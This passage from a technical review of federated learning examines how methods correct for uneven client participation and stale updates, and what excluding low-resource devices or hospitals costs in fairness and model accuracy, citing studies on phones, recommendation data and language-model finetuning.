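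FedAU estimates 1/pᵢ as the average number of rounds from one participation to the next. A client that joins in rounds 3, 4 and 11 has intervals of 3, 1 and 7 rounds, so its weight after round 11 is 3.67. Early in training, one long absence can make this average far too high. FedAU therefore ends any interval that reaches K rounds and starts a new one. With K = 5, the 7-round interval splits into intervals of 5 and 2 rounds, and the weight falls to 2.75.

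The cutoff trades one error for another. A small K gives each client more intervals to average, which makes its weight steadier, but it underestimates the weights of clients that rarely join. Wang and Ji bounded the average squared error in the weights by a constant multiple of

K log T / T + (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)²ᴷ

The first term reflects the noise and grows with K, while the second reflects the underestimate and shrinks as K increases. If K grows slowly with the number of rounds T, both terms go to zero, and FedAU converges to a point where the gradient of the original objective is zero. This result assumes smooth losses, unbiased gradients with bounded noise, bounded heterogeneity, and participation that is independent across clients and rounds. It also requires either weights that are already close to correct or a bounded overall gradient. Every pᵢ must be positive, because a client with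 pᵢ = 0 contributes a term to the sum that never shrinks.

Wang and Ji tested FedAU on four image datasets with 250 simulated clients, whose participation probabilities depended on their data and went as low as 2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with independent participation, ordinary averaging reached 74.1 per cent test accuracy and FedAU with a cutoff of K = 50 reached 77.3. On CINIC-10 the gain was larger, from 56.6 to 62.7 per cent. With this cutoff, a client that joins in 2 per cent of rounds gets an average weight of about 32, whereas full correction would require 50. Evidently, much of the benefit does not depend on full correction.

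FedAU did slightly better than weights calculated from the true probabilities. Over 10,000 rounds, a client with a 2 per cent chance of joining each round might join 172 or 228 times instead of the expected 200, and FedAU adapts to how often the client actually joined. It also adds almost no overhead, since each client stores only three extra numbers. The client can apply the weight before sending its update, so FedAU works with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates.

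Finetuning often ends long before estimates of how often each client takes part become reliable. In a run of three rounds, like the one in *Flow of Knowledge*, a client that joins each round with probability 1/4 has a 42 per cent chance of missing all of them. In cross-device federations, most clients train at most once. Wang and Ji cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can converge to the original objective in this setting without further information. They suggest that devices of the same model in similar locations could share a single estimate, which works only if those devices take part equally often.

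*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) loosens another common requirement, that every client have some minimum chance of joining in every round. It applies the condition to a window of rounds instead, so a client can be absent for several rounds in a row. But the analysis still assumes that clients become unavailable independently of one another, which would not hold if a regional power cut or a shared habit of charging at night affected many of them at once.

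### Accepting late updates

A server that excludes clients only because they are slow could instead use their updates when they arrive. In *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) describe a common practice in synchronous training called over-selection, in which the server starts 30 per cent more clients than it needs and keeps the fastest replies. They warn that this wastes the other clients' work and biases the selection. If a fifth of all devices are slow and the server starts 13 clients but keeps only the first 10 replies, slow devices supply only about 4 per cent of the updates it keeps.

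Nguyen and colleagues proposed FedBuff, which lets clients train at their own pace. The server collects updates in a buffer and changes the global model once the buffer holds a set number, usually ten. A slow client's update still counts, but it is stale because the client computed it from an older version of the global model. The buffer limits this staleness. If up to 100 updates arrive while a slow client trains, a server with a buffer of ten changes the global model at most ten times, instead of up to 100. The buffer also makes secure aggregation possible, which isn't the case when the server applies each update separately.

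Their convergence theorem assumes smooth losses, unbiased gradients, and bounds on gradient noise, gradient size, client heterogeneity and staleness. The error from staleness grows with the square of the maximum delay but fades as training continues. However, the model approaches an optimum of f only if clients also contribute in the right proportions, which accepting late updates does not guarantee.

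Suppose each client in the worked example starts again as soon as it finishes, and the weak clients take four times as long as the strong ones. A strong client then sends four updates for every one from a weak client. The two strong clients send eight updates in total, the same number as the eight weak clients, and the model settles at 0.5, just as when the weak clients joined a quarter as often. A high-end phone can easily be a hundred times slower than a fast GPU. At that ratio, the model settles at about 0.04 and the average loss is 0.37, hardly better than the 0.40 from leaving the weak clients out.

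Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, call this effect heterogeneity amplification. They split the error of an asynchronous update into sampling noise, bias from using only some of the clients, and error due to delay. In FedBuff and similar methods, the last two reinforce each other. While a slow client trains, faster clients keep pulling the global model towards their own data, so the longer the delay, the further the global model moves from the version the slow client started with.

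The paper's algorithm, ACE, avoids the imbalance by storing the latest gradient from every client. When a new gradient arrives, the server replaces that client's old one and updates the model using the average of all the stored gradients. Fast clients refresh their gradients more often, but every client has equal weight in each update, so in the worked example the model would settle at 0.8. The convergence proof assumes smooth losses, unbiased gradients with bounded noise and a maximum delay, but no limit on how much the clients' data differ. It also allows only one local step per update, which loses the communication savings that make FedAvg attractive.

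With LoRA, the stored gradients can take little space. The adapter for LLaMA2-7B has about 20 million values, so a server would need roughly 7.5 GB to store the gradients of 100 clients. Staleness is a bigger problem. Wang and Ji tested MIFA, a method for synchronous rounds that also stores the latest update from every client. When clients took part in a fixed cycle, with long gaps between turns, MIFA reached 70.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.3 per cent for ordinary averaging.

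Chang and colleagues handle very long delays with a variant that ignores gradients older than a threshold. In their simulations, with 100 clients and 500 updates of the global model, thresholds between 10 and 50 updates worked well. With a threshold of 1, the model learned mostly from the fast clients, and with one of 100 or more, it used too many outdated gradients. A threshold is still a deadline, though a much more generous one.

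Ying and colleagues' algorithm, FOCUS, also keeps each absent client's last known gradient in the total that guides each step, and allows several local steps. It converges to the exact optimum without estimating participation frequencies, as long as every client has a nonzero chance of joining. However, the largest learning rate that the proof allows can shrink with the 1.5th power of the rarest client's participation rate. If that client joins a tenth as often, the proof may require a learning rate about 32 times smaller.

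*Papaya* (2021) describes an asynchronous system for training a next-word model on millions of devices. Over-selection biased the model against slow devices, which tended to hold more data, but asynchronous training did not. This does not contradict Chang and colleagues. If the server replaces each finished device with a random one from a huge population, slow devices contribute late but about as often as fast ones. In a federation of ten hospitals that all train continuously, the fast hospitals contribute more often than the slow ones.

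*Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) simulated client delays of minutes, hours or days, modelled on real applications. FedAvg, FedBuff and a third standard method struggled to learn from the most delayed clients. Two new algorithms did better on these clients' data. One uses distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, and the second averages the model's weights over time.

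Delay may harm large models more. Luo and colleagues report that the accuracy of large transformers, the type of network behind current language models, drops quickly once updates are more than a few steps late. They describe a compromise, bounded staleness, in which fast sites run ahead of slow ones but must wait once their lead reaches a set limit. For federated finetuning with LoRA, *AlignFed* (2026) compares its own asynchronous method with two existing methods that it combines with FedBuff's buffer. Its method beat both on most measures on Llama3-8B, which suggests that buffering alone does not fully correct for stale adapter updates.

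### Clients that can never join

None of these corrections reaches a client that cannot train the model at all. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, separates enrolment, which determines whether a client can ever take part, from participation in a given round. The probability that a client contributes to a round is the product of the two:

p = p_enrol × p_round

Most research corrects for how often enrolled clients join but not for which clients enroll. If the enrolled clients are mostly large hospitals, weighting them by how often they join gives an accurate average of the enrolled hospitals, but not of all the hospitals the model is meant to serve.

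Morishita proved that more training cannot reduce the resulting error below a floor proportional to ε²G²/μ, where ε is the largest relative error in the weights and G measures how much the clients' gradients differ. If the server ignores enrolment, a client with a 70 per cent chance of enrolling has a weight error of 0.3. The theorem assumes smooth and strongly convex losses, well-behaved gradient noise, suitable step sizes and a sufficiently small ε. A client that can never enrol has an error of 1 and is excluded by a separate condition, which requires every relevant type of client to have a positive chance of contributing.

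That condition concerns types of clients, so similar hospitals that can train may represent one that cannot. Morishita's method, FedIPW, estimates both probabilities from characteristics such as device type and region, and weights each update by the inverse of their product. It is unbiased if clients with the same characteristics would send the same update on average, whether or not they take part. In simulations with a simple classifier on artificial data, correcting only for participation left a gap that widened as enrolment became more uneven, while FedIPW stayed close to the result obtained with the true probabilities.

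Estimating enrolment probabilities requires information about each client that did not enrol, which the server may not have. Morishita therefore also proposes a rougher correction, called calibration, that needs only summary figures for the whole population. If 70 per cent of a country's hospitals are small but only 20 per cent of the enrolled ones are, the server can give each small hospital a weight of 3.5 and each large one a weight of 0.375. In the simulations, calibration closed much of the gap when the summary figures were accurate but became unreliable when they were very noisy.

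Calibration fails if no small hospital has enrolled, because the server then has no small hospital's update to count more heavily. It can also fail if the few small hospitals with GPUs differ from the rest, perhaps because they are research centres with unusual patients. In the worked example, both strong clients have a = 0, so no choice of weights moves the model away from 0. If one of them had a = 1, the optimum for all ten clients would be 0.9. The server could reach it by giving that client 90 per cent of the weight, but a single client would then represent eight others.

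## Whether weak devices hold different data

The bias from leaving out weak clients depends on whether their data differs from that of strong clients. Measurements on phones show that hardware and data are weakly correlated. For hospitals and other institutions, this correlation is still an assumption.

### The argument from ownership

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) raises the concern that a server keeping the fastest replies favours devices with fast processors. These tend to be newer, and people with more money are more likely to own them. A language model trained this way might learn too much from people with high-end phones and good internet connections. People who own no suitable device are left out whichever replies the server keeps.

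Later papers repeat the warning. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that rules for selecting clients often favour powerful, well-connected devices. Hard and colleagues describe a hypothetical speech recognition model that makes more errors on some dialects because slow phones are underrepresented in its training.

This argument holds only if a device's hardware correlates with its owner's circumstances and those circumstances affect the data. Kairouz and colleagues left the size of the resulting bias as an open question. They thought the biggest obstacle was lack of access to a representative fleet of devices. Few researchers outside the companies that run large apps and networks have such access.

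### Phone models and movement in one capital

*Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a mobile network operator's data on 53,253 phones of 178 models in a European capital over 14 days in July and August 2024. The network recorded which base stations each phone connected to as its owner moved around. The researchers placed the stations on a grid of 500-metre squares, turning each phone's record into a sequence of squares.

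They grouped the phone models into three tiers by age, price and processor speed. The typical high-tier model was 21 months old and the typical low-tier model was 51 months old. The high-tier model cost about six times as much as the low-tier model and scored four times as high on a processor benchmark. High-tier phones made up 48.5 per cent of the sample, mid-tier 29.4 per cent and low-tier 22.1 per cent.

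Two numbers describe how an owner moved on a given day. Entropy measures how evenly the owner's time was spread over the squares visited:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of time spent in square j. Someone who stays in one square all day has an entropy of 0, and someone who divides the day equally between four squares has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. The radius of gyration measures the typical distance from the centre of the day's movements. A commuter who travels only between two distant places has low entropy but a large radius.

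Owners of better phones scored higher on both measures of movement. Zanella and colleagues ranked the 178 phone models by capability and by their owners' median movement. The correlation between the rankings was 0.762 for entropy and 0.770 for the radius, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

These correlations describe phone models rather than individual owners, who vary widely. Taking the median over all owners of a model removes most of that variation. The researchers' fitted curves have a mean entropy of 1.74 for high-tier phones and 1.44 for low-tier phones, both with a standard deviation of 1.05. Under these curves, a random high-tier phone has higher entropy than a random low-tier phone only about 58 per cent of the time, but leaving out the whole low tier would still shift the average.

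The weekly pattern also differed by tier. On Sundays, entropy was 13 per cent below its weekly peak for high-tier phones and up to 22 per cent below for the other tiers.

### The weak link to deprivation

To test the socioeconomic part of the argument, Zanella and colleagues used each phone's location between midnight and eight in the morning to estimate where its owner lived. They looked up the area's official deprivation rank, which combines measures such as income, health, crime and housing. Low-tier phones were more common in deprived areas.

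The difference was small, but with more than 50,000 phones it was still statistically significant. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.03 between the high and low tiers and 0.05 between the mid and low tiers. So for any cutoff between deprived areas and the rest, the share of mid-tier phones that fall in deprived areas is within about five percentage points of the share of low-tier phones that do.

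Individual incomes may differ more than this, because each area has 1,000 to 3,000 residents who are not all equally well off. But the study had no personal information about the owners. It gives good evidence that data differs between phone models, but only weak evidence that wealth is the reason.

Geography may matter more. In the operator's nationwide records from 2022, only 16.2 per cent of phones were high-tier and 40.6 per cent were low-tier. The comparison with the capital is rough because the researchers had to redraw the tiers for that year, but a nationwide federation that accepted only high-tier phones would probably overrepresent data from the capital.

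### Excluding and balancing the tiers

Zanella and colleagues then tested how the mix of tiers affects a federated model. They trained a small neural network to predict a phone's next location from 20 consecutive points in its record. They divided the phones' records into three pools, called silos, much as an operator might divide them between regional data centres. Each silo trained a copy of the model on a server GPU, and FedAvg combined the three copies over ten rounds. Because the phones did no training, slow hardware played no part, and the setup isolates the effect of whose data the model learns from.

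The researchers considered a model fair if its errors were similar for all three tiers. They ranked the prediction errors by size and applied the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The test's effect size, ε², is 0 if a phone's tier explains none of the variation in the ranks and 1 if it explains all of it. The change in fairness is the percentage by which ε² falls:

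change in fairness = 100 × (ε²_baseline − ε²_new) / ε²_baseline

For example, a rise in ε² from 0.0100 to 0.0116 would count as a 16 per cent loss of fairness. The table shows the results with FedAvg.

| Phones in each silo | Mean error | Median error | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix of tiers (baseline) | 737 m | 308 m | – |
| Low tier excluded | 738 m | 314 m | −16.23% |
| Equal thirds from each tier | 731 m | 313 m | +34.49% |
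| 70% from one tier, 15% from each other tier | 742 m | 322 m | −48.32% |
| One tier only | 753 m | 338 m | −36.99% |

Excluding low-tier phones reduced fairness by 16.23 per cent but hardly changed the average error. A developer who checked only the average would have seen no reason to keep those phones. Balancing the tiers improved fairness by 34.49 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

An operator that does not know its clients' phone models could use FedProx instead of FedAvg. FedProx adds a penalty during local training that keeps each silo's copy close to the global model. It improved fairness over the baseline by 21.46 per cent with the natural mix of tiers, but by only 4.04 per cent when low-tier phones were excluded.

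Exclusion therefore reduced fairness with both algorithms, which makes the direction of the effect fairly credible. Its size is less certain because the results do not include the spread across repeated runs. The percentages also do not show how large the gap between tiers was at the start, or which tier had the largest errors.

In pairwise tests with FedAvg, excluding the low tier widened the gap between the high and low tiers by 6.9 per cent and the gap between the high and mid tiers by 10.3 per cent, although the high and mid tiers were both still in training. Worse performance on the excluded phones alone does not explain the second result.

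Balancing does not always give weak devices more influence. In the capital, it raised the low tier's share of phones from 22 to 33 per cent. With the nationwide mix from 2022, the same rule would lower that share from 41 to 33 per cent and double the share of high-tier phones.

### Preferences in recommendation data

Zanella and colleagues built on earlier work at Meta. In *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined data from a recommendation system with billions of users. For one feature that matters for good recommendations, they counted how often the ten most common values occurred on low-end, mid-range and high-end devices. One value occurred almost only on low-end devices, and another was rare on them but common on the better devices.

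They then trained a recommendation model with and without the data from low-end devices. Leaving out these data lowered accuracy for low-end users by 17.6 times the average drop. The paper reports each drop relative to the average, so the absolute drop could still be small. But the result comes from real users on their own devices, which makes it some of the most direct evidence that leaving out low-end devices hurts their users.

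Maeng and colleagues also explained why earlier research had missed the problem. Simulations usually assigned device types to clients at random, which rules out any link between hardware and data. To show the effect, they assigned users in two public datasets to artificial device tiers according to their clicks. On Taobao, a dataset of advertisement clicks, excluding the low tier opened a gap of 29 to 44 per cent between the tiers' changes in accuracy when the links were strongest, compared with under 2 per cent when assignment was random. The strongest links were more extreme than the setting they considered similar to their real data.

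On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the gaps were about a tenth as large. Maeng and colleagues suggest that people agree more about which films are good than about which advertisements interest them. If so, one model can serve everyone fairly well even if it learned from only some of them. The same may apply to a language task such as recognising drug names, where hospitals largely agree on the right answer.

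Including weak devices by giving them a smaller share of the work does not always solve the problem. Maeng and colleagues gave weaker devices narrower versions of the model to train. On Taobao, the gap between tiers was only 0.045 per cent when the tiers were random, but 5.63 per cent in the setting similar to real data.

### Devices that change the data themselves

Hardware can also affect data even if all owners behave alike. Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024), in *HeteroSwitch*, fixed nine phones to a tripod in a dark room and photographed the same images on a monitor. The phones were a high-end, a mid-range and a low-end model from each of Samsung, LG and Google. An image classifier trained on one phone's pictures lost, on average, 19.4 per cent of its accuracy on pictures from another phone.

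Both cameras and software contributed. The losses were larger with raw sensor data, so the phones' image processing removes some of the differences between cameras, but it also introduces new ones. When Kim and colleagues left out the step that corrects colours for the lighting, accuracy fell by 56 per cent.

Their exclusion test is a counterexample to the other studies, and it suggests that different data alone do not prove exclusion is harmful. They left one phone model at a time out of federated training, then tested the classifier on pictures from the omitted phone. Accuracy fell for the Galaxy S9, as expected, but generally rose for older phones such as the Galaxy S6, Nexus 5X and LG G4. These older phones have lower resolution and simpler image processing, and the classifier evidently learned enough from the other phones to handle their pictures.

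New phones can also be at a disadvantage. When Kim and colleagues represented each phone model in proportion to its market share, two older Galaxy phones dominated training. The Galaxy S22, the newest Samsung in the test, had the lowest accuracy, even though it was the third most common phone.

Some devices cannot record certain data. Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026), in *Device-Tier Heterogeneity in Federated Health-Risk Scoring*, consider homes that share health measurements to predict diabetes. A basic home has a scale and a blood-pressure cuff, while a premium home also has a glucose sensor. They simulated these differences by hiding measurements in the survey records of 9,360 American adults.

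A model that used only the measurements available in every home scored 0.771, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the server averaged each parameter only over the homes that measured the corresponding feature, the score rose to 0.910. This improvement is probably overstated, because the stand-in for the glucose sensor was a laboratory value that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Yune and colleagues also chose which devices each home had, so their results provide no evidence about who buys which device.

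Typed text does not depend on a camera or a glucose sensor, but autocorrect, dictation software or a hospital's note templates could shape it in a similar way. Neither study tested this.

### Slow phones and heavy users

Weak devices may also hold more or less data than strong ones, and there is evidence for both. In the study by Zanella and colleagues, a day's record averaged 155 points for high-tier phones, 121 for mid-tier phones and 99 for low-tier phones. If the server weights clients by data size, high-tier phones then have even more influence than their share of clients alone would give them.

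In *Papaya*, by contrast, the slow devices tended to hold more data. Discarding the slowest replies made the next-word prediction model 6 per cent worse overall and about 50 per cent worse for clients with many examples.

The two findings are compatible if the devices in *Papaya* were slow mainly because they had more text to process. Hard and colleagues point out that its timings reflect both the amount of data and the speed of the hardware. Their measurements from a real system that trains phones to recognise spoken keywords suggest that hardware matters too. Training took 26 seconds on the median device and 270 seconds at the 99th percentile, and the time for a single training step differed across devices by a factor of five to ten.

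Which clients are likely to be excluded therefore depends on the rule. A deadline can exclude heavy users with good phones, while a memory requirement excludes old and cheap phones, whose owners may produce less data. Memory is often the main barrier in finetuning language models, so comparing hardware tiers is more relevant there than comparing response times.

### Text and institutions

None of these studies finetunes a language model. *Papaya* comes closest, but it trained a next-word model for phones and did not compare tiers of hardware. People's writing could well vary with their type of phone, since age, region and income can influence both vocabulary and choice of device. It is unknown how strong that link is or how much it would affect a pretrained model.

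There is even less evidence on institutions. A brief search of research preprints found no study that relates hospitals' GPUs to their patients or clinical notes, though hospital surveys or the medical literature may contain such data. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) asserts that many hospitals lack the infrastructure to train a shared language model, but gives no figures.

*Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI* (2025) argues that regional hospitals, clinics in emerging markets and specialist centres with under-represented patients often have less developed systems for complying with data rules. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it, and a hospital with weak compliance systems may still have GPUs.

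How a federation's own members differ matters more to it than the pattern across hospitals in general. If only two of ten hospitals can train, their data can differ from the rest by chance and skew the model, even if hardware and data are unrelated across hospitals in general. Barlow and colleagues found clear differences even between two hospitals in the same city.

A hospital that can run the model but not train it can still check this. It can measure the loss on its own notes before and after the others finetune the model, and send the server only those two numbers. If the loss falls much less than at the strong hospitals, the model has probably missed something specific to the weak hospital's notes. Kairouz and colleagues warn that federations typically evaluate a model on the same platform that trained it, so the evaluation has similar biases to the training. A federation that tests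 its model only at hospitals with GPUs would miss the problem.

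## What exclusion costs in measured accuracy

Researchers have run two kinds of experiment to measure how much accuracy the global model loses when weak clients are excluded. Some assign memory to clients at random, so excluding the weak ones mainly reduces the amount of training data. Others give weak clients different data from the rest, so excluding them also skews the training data. The losses range from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points.

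### Clients excluded at random

In *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded when 136,000 phones were idle, charging and on wi-fi during one week in early 2020, then simulated federated training on those schedules. Accuracy was 3.1 per cent lower on average, and up to 9.2 per cent lower, than in an ideal federation of equally fast phones that are always available. By the time the models converged, more than 30 per cent of the phones had never taken part, and the most active 30 per cent had done 81 per cent of the computing.

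That is a modest loss for so much missing data. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues randomly assigned each simulated client a schedule and a processor speed, so the phones that never trained had much the same mix of data as the rest. The networks were also small, and phones dropped out because of interruptions, poor connections and slow training.

With language models, memory becomes the main obstacle. Wu and colleagues measured its effect when they tested FedPruner, which gives each device a reduced version of the model. They divided a set of instructions and answers among 20 simulated devices, then finetuned three models with FedIT, which combines LoRA with FedAvg, using only the devices with enough memory. For comparison, they ran LoRA on all 20 devices, ignoring memory limits. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks covering truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction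 following and reasoning.

| Model | Devices able to train | Before finetuning | Able devices only (FedIT) | All devices (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion parameters) | 60% | 26.07 | 26.26 | 27.51 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 15% | 35.90 | 36.57 | 40.27 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0% | 40.97 | 40.97 | 48.58 |

In the last row, no device could train the 13B model, so the federation kept the pretrained model and missed the entire 7.6-point gain. With the 7B model, training on three of the 20 devices gained 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the full federation. The losses were largest on truthfulness and following instructions, at more than five points each, and smallest on general knowledge, at 1.6 points.

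The TinyLLaMA row is harder to interpret. With 60 per cent of the devices, the federation kept only 13 per cent of the gain, about the same proportion as the 7B model kept with 15 per cent. But the whole gain was only 1.4 points, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied across its repeated runs. On the general-knowledge test, which has four possible answers per question, TinyLLaMA scored about 25 per cent in all three conditions, no better than guessing.

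Wu and colleagues assigned memory at random, so these gaps do not measure the effect of data that correlates with device resources. The gaps may also reflect more than the loss of data. The server selects two of the 20 devices in each round. If it selects from all 20 and weak devices do nothing, then with three able devices about 72 per cent of rounds produce no update. If it selects only from the three able devices, they train repeatedly on the same few texts. Either problem could lower the score, and a server could reduce both by adjusting how long it trains.

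The choice of method also matters. FedSA-LoRA, which shares only the A matrices and keeps each device's B matrix local, reached 38.82 on LLaMA2-7B with the same 15 per cent of devices. That is two thirds of the gain that ordinary LoRA achieved with all 20 devices. FedSA-LoRA might also do better with all 20, so how much accuracy it loses through exclusion is unknown. But the 3.7-point gap between FedIT and full participation clearly does not apply to every method that leaves out 85 per cent of the devices.

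### Smaller models and longer texts

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for ChainFed, a method that trains a model a few layers at a time. They finetuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. When devices without enough memory dropped out, accuracy fell by 8.5 points with IID data and by 11.8 points with non-IID data. To make the data non-IID, Wu and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give each client a random mix of classes. The paper says that memory varied across devices but doesn't describe any link between a device's memory and its data.

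Random exclusion can hurt accuracy more with non-IID data because a few clients with unusual mixes represent the federation less well than a few typical ones. But the extra drop in accuracy was small across tasks. The paper's main results cover three further datasets and include FedAdapter, a method that needs the whole model in memory. Compared with training adapters on all devices, FedAdapter's accuracy with BERT was an average of 6.6 points lower on IID data and 7.6 points lower on non-IID data. The gap was slightly smaller with non-IID data on one dataset, which contains questions sorted by topic. FedAdapter also changes the adapters' configuration during training, so exclusion may not explain the whole gap.

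Here the cost of exclusion depended heavily on which model the federation chose. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, needs less memory. On IID data, the averages over the four datasets were:

| Model | All devices | Able devices only (FedAdapter) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.1% | 78.9% |
| BERT | 81.2% | 74.6% |

BERT beat the smaller DistilBERT by 0.1 points when all devices took part, but fell 4.3 points behind it when weak devices were excluded. A federation that chose DistilBERT would have avoided most of the damage without any new training method. Choosing a smaller model works only when it is nearly as good as the larger one, which is less likely for harder tasks. In the FedPruner tests, LLaMA2-13B scored higher before finetuning than LLaMA2-7B did after finetuning on all devices.

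Text length also determined which devices could train. No device could train RoBERTa-large, the biggest of the three classifiers, on the three datasets with texts of up to 256 tokens. Some devices could train it on the fourth dataset, which had news articles cut to 64 tokens, because shorter texts need less memory for activations. Accuracy there was still 11.5 points lower than with all devices on IID data.

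### Data that depend on the device

An experiment can measure skew only if its strong and weak clients have different data. *CoCoFL* (Pfeiffer, Rapp and colleagues, 2022) met this condition while testing a method that lets weak devices train some layers and freeze the others. It divided the devices into three equal groups. Strong devices could train the whole network, medium devices had two thirds of the strong devices' computing power and memory, and weak devices had one third. The simplest baseline ran FedAvg on only the strong devices.

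The paper compares IID data with resource-correlated data, in which some classes occur mainly or only in one group of devices. The table shows the percentage accuracy of FedAvg with all devices at full strength and with only the strong third.

| Task | IID, all | IID, strong only | Correlated, all | Correlated, strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 84.3 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 50.9 |
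| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 57.0 | 35.2 | 53.0 | 23.7 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86.2 | 86.1 | 82.9 | 64.9 |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 49.1 | 40.5 | 49.4 | 40.3 |

The two effects are easiest to separate on FEMNIST. Excluding two thirds of the devices lowered accuracy by 0.1 points when their data resembled the other devices' data, and by 18 points when it didn't. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy was 7.8 points with similar data and 24 points with different data.

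Pfeiffer and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 data that were non-IID but unrelated to hardware, and exclusion lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, which is between the other two losses. On CINIC-10, a larger set of similar photographs, accuracy fell by 9.5 points with IID data, 5.6 with unrelated skew and 22.7 with skew correlated with hardware. Correlated skew increased the loss from exclusion on all of the photograph and handwriting tasks in the table, but unrelated skew did not reliably do so. The exact losses are uncertain. In the correlated FEMNIST test, accuracy with the strong devices alone had a standard deviation of 7.8 points over three runs, probably because it depended heavily on which classes those devices happened to hold.

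The Shakespeare task is the only one in the table that uses text, and there the correlation made almost no difference. Each group of devices held different plays, yet exclusion lowered accuracy by 8.6 points with IID data and 9.1 with correlated data. Plays by one author share most of their vocabulary and spelling, so a network that predicts the next character can probably learn nearly as much from one play as from another, and loses accuracy because it has less text to train on. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained all these networks from random starting values, so the networks had to learn everything from the clients' data. A pretrained language model has already learned to spell, so it should lose less accuracy when clients are missing.

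### A test with language models

Wang and colleagues tested resource-correlated data with pretrained language models. They wanted to produce artificial text that organisations can share in place of private records. Strong clients finetune a model together, and the model then generates new texts on request, such as a three-star restaurant review. The researchers trained a separate classifier on these texts and tested it on real ones. The classifier's accuracy therefore measures the effect of exclusion indirectly, through the artificial texts used to train it.

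The Yelp experiment had 100 clients with 15,000 reviews each, ten of them strong. The strong clients finetuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which then generated 10,000 reviews. The table shows how well a classifier trained on these reviews predicted the star ratings of real ones. The method includes weak clients by having them vote on the generated texts, but they did not yet vote in these runs, which also used no privacy noise.

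| Ratings held by strong clients | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All five (IID) | 0.666 | 0.646 |
| 1, 3 and 5 stars | 0.648 | 0.617 |
| 3 and 5 stars | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| 1 and 5 stars | 0.570 | 0.497 |
| 1 and 3 stars | 0.539 | 0.401 |

The number of strong clients is the same in every row, so the differences come from the data they hold. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 12.7 points. That understates the damage, because a classifier that always guesses the most common rating is right 44 per cent of the time, and the model's lead over that classifier shrank from 22 points to 10. F1, which is less inflated by such guessing, fell by 24.5 points.

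When the strong clients held one-, three- and five-star reviews, accuracy was only 1.9 points below the IID result, even though two- and four-star reviews were missing. GPT-2 could apparently write usable four-star reviews after being finetuned on three- and five-star ones. It did much worse on ratings outside the range it was finetuned on. If the same holds for clinical text, leaving out a hospital matters most when its patients are unlike those of any hospital included in training.

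The server still used some information from the weak clients in this test. In the method's algorithm, every client, strong or weak, reports how many of its texts carry each label, and the server requests artificial texts in those proportions. The classifier therefore trained on texts labelled with all five ratings, in roughly the right amounts, even when the strong clients held only two. The measured loss comes from how well GPT-2 wrote each kind of review. If the weak clients had been completely absent, the server could have requested only one- and three-star reviews, and the classifier could never have predicted any other rating. Complete exclusion would therefore probably lower accuracy by more than 12.7 points with the same data.

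### Medical abstracts

The second experiment used a larger version of GPT-2 and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Two of the 20 clients were strong, and each client had 2,250 abstracts. For each of several subjects, a classifier decided whether an abstract belonged to it. With IID data, its accuracy for Chemicals and Drugs was 69.0 per cent. This fell to 57.0 per cent when the strong clients' data covered only Persons and Healthcare.

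Artificial abstracts from the model without finetuning gave 64.6 per cent accuracy on the same task, so finetuning on the strong clients' skewed data made the result for this subject worse.

Accuracy fell less for other subjects, by 4.6 points for Persons, 3.7 for Anatomy and 1.3 for Diseases. Some skewed splits gave higher accuracy than IID data. When the strong clients' data covered Diseases, Persons and Healthcare, accuracy for Diseases was 86.6 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for IID data. Training on a concentrated sample may improve accuracy for a subject more than training on a mixed one, but the classifier was trained on only 1,000 artificial abstracts, so chance could also explain part of the difference. The PubMed figures are better evidence that skew can reduce accuracy than of the usual size of the loss.

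Part of the harm may come from overtraining. Wang and colleagues also tested a model on finding medical terms in text. With strong clients limited to Persons and Healthcare, its F1 score was 0.578, but the score rose to 0.804 when the researchers added noise during training for privacy. They suggest that the model trained without noise had fitted its narrow data too closely. If so, a federation could recover some of the loss by training less aggressively, even without the weak clients.

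### Larger models and privacy noise

A larger pretrained model was much less sensitive to skew than GPT-2, which is old and small. Wang and colleagues repeated the Yelp test with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, finetuned with LoRA. These runs used differential privacy with an epsilon of 8, so the fair comparison is with GPT-2 at the same setting.

| Ratings held by strong clients | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with LLaMA |
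|---|---|---|
| All five (IID) | 0.628 | 0.668 |
| 3 and 5 stars | 0.563 | 0.652 |
| 1 and 5 stars | 0.566 | 0.635 |
| 1 and 3 stars | 0.527 | 0.660 |

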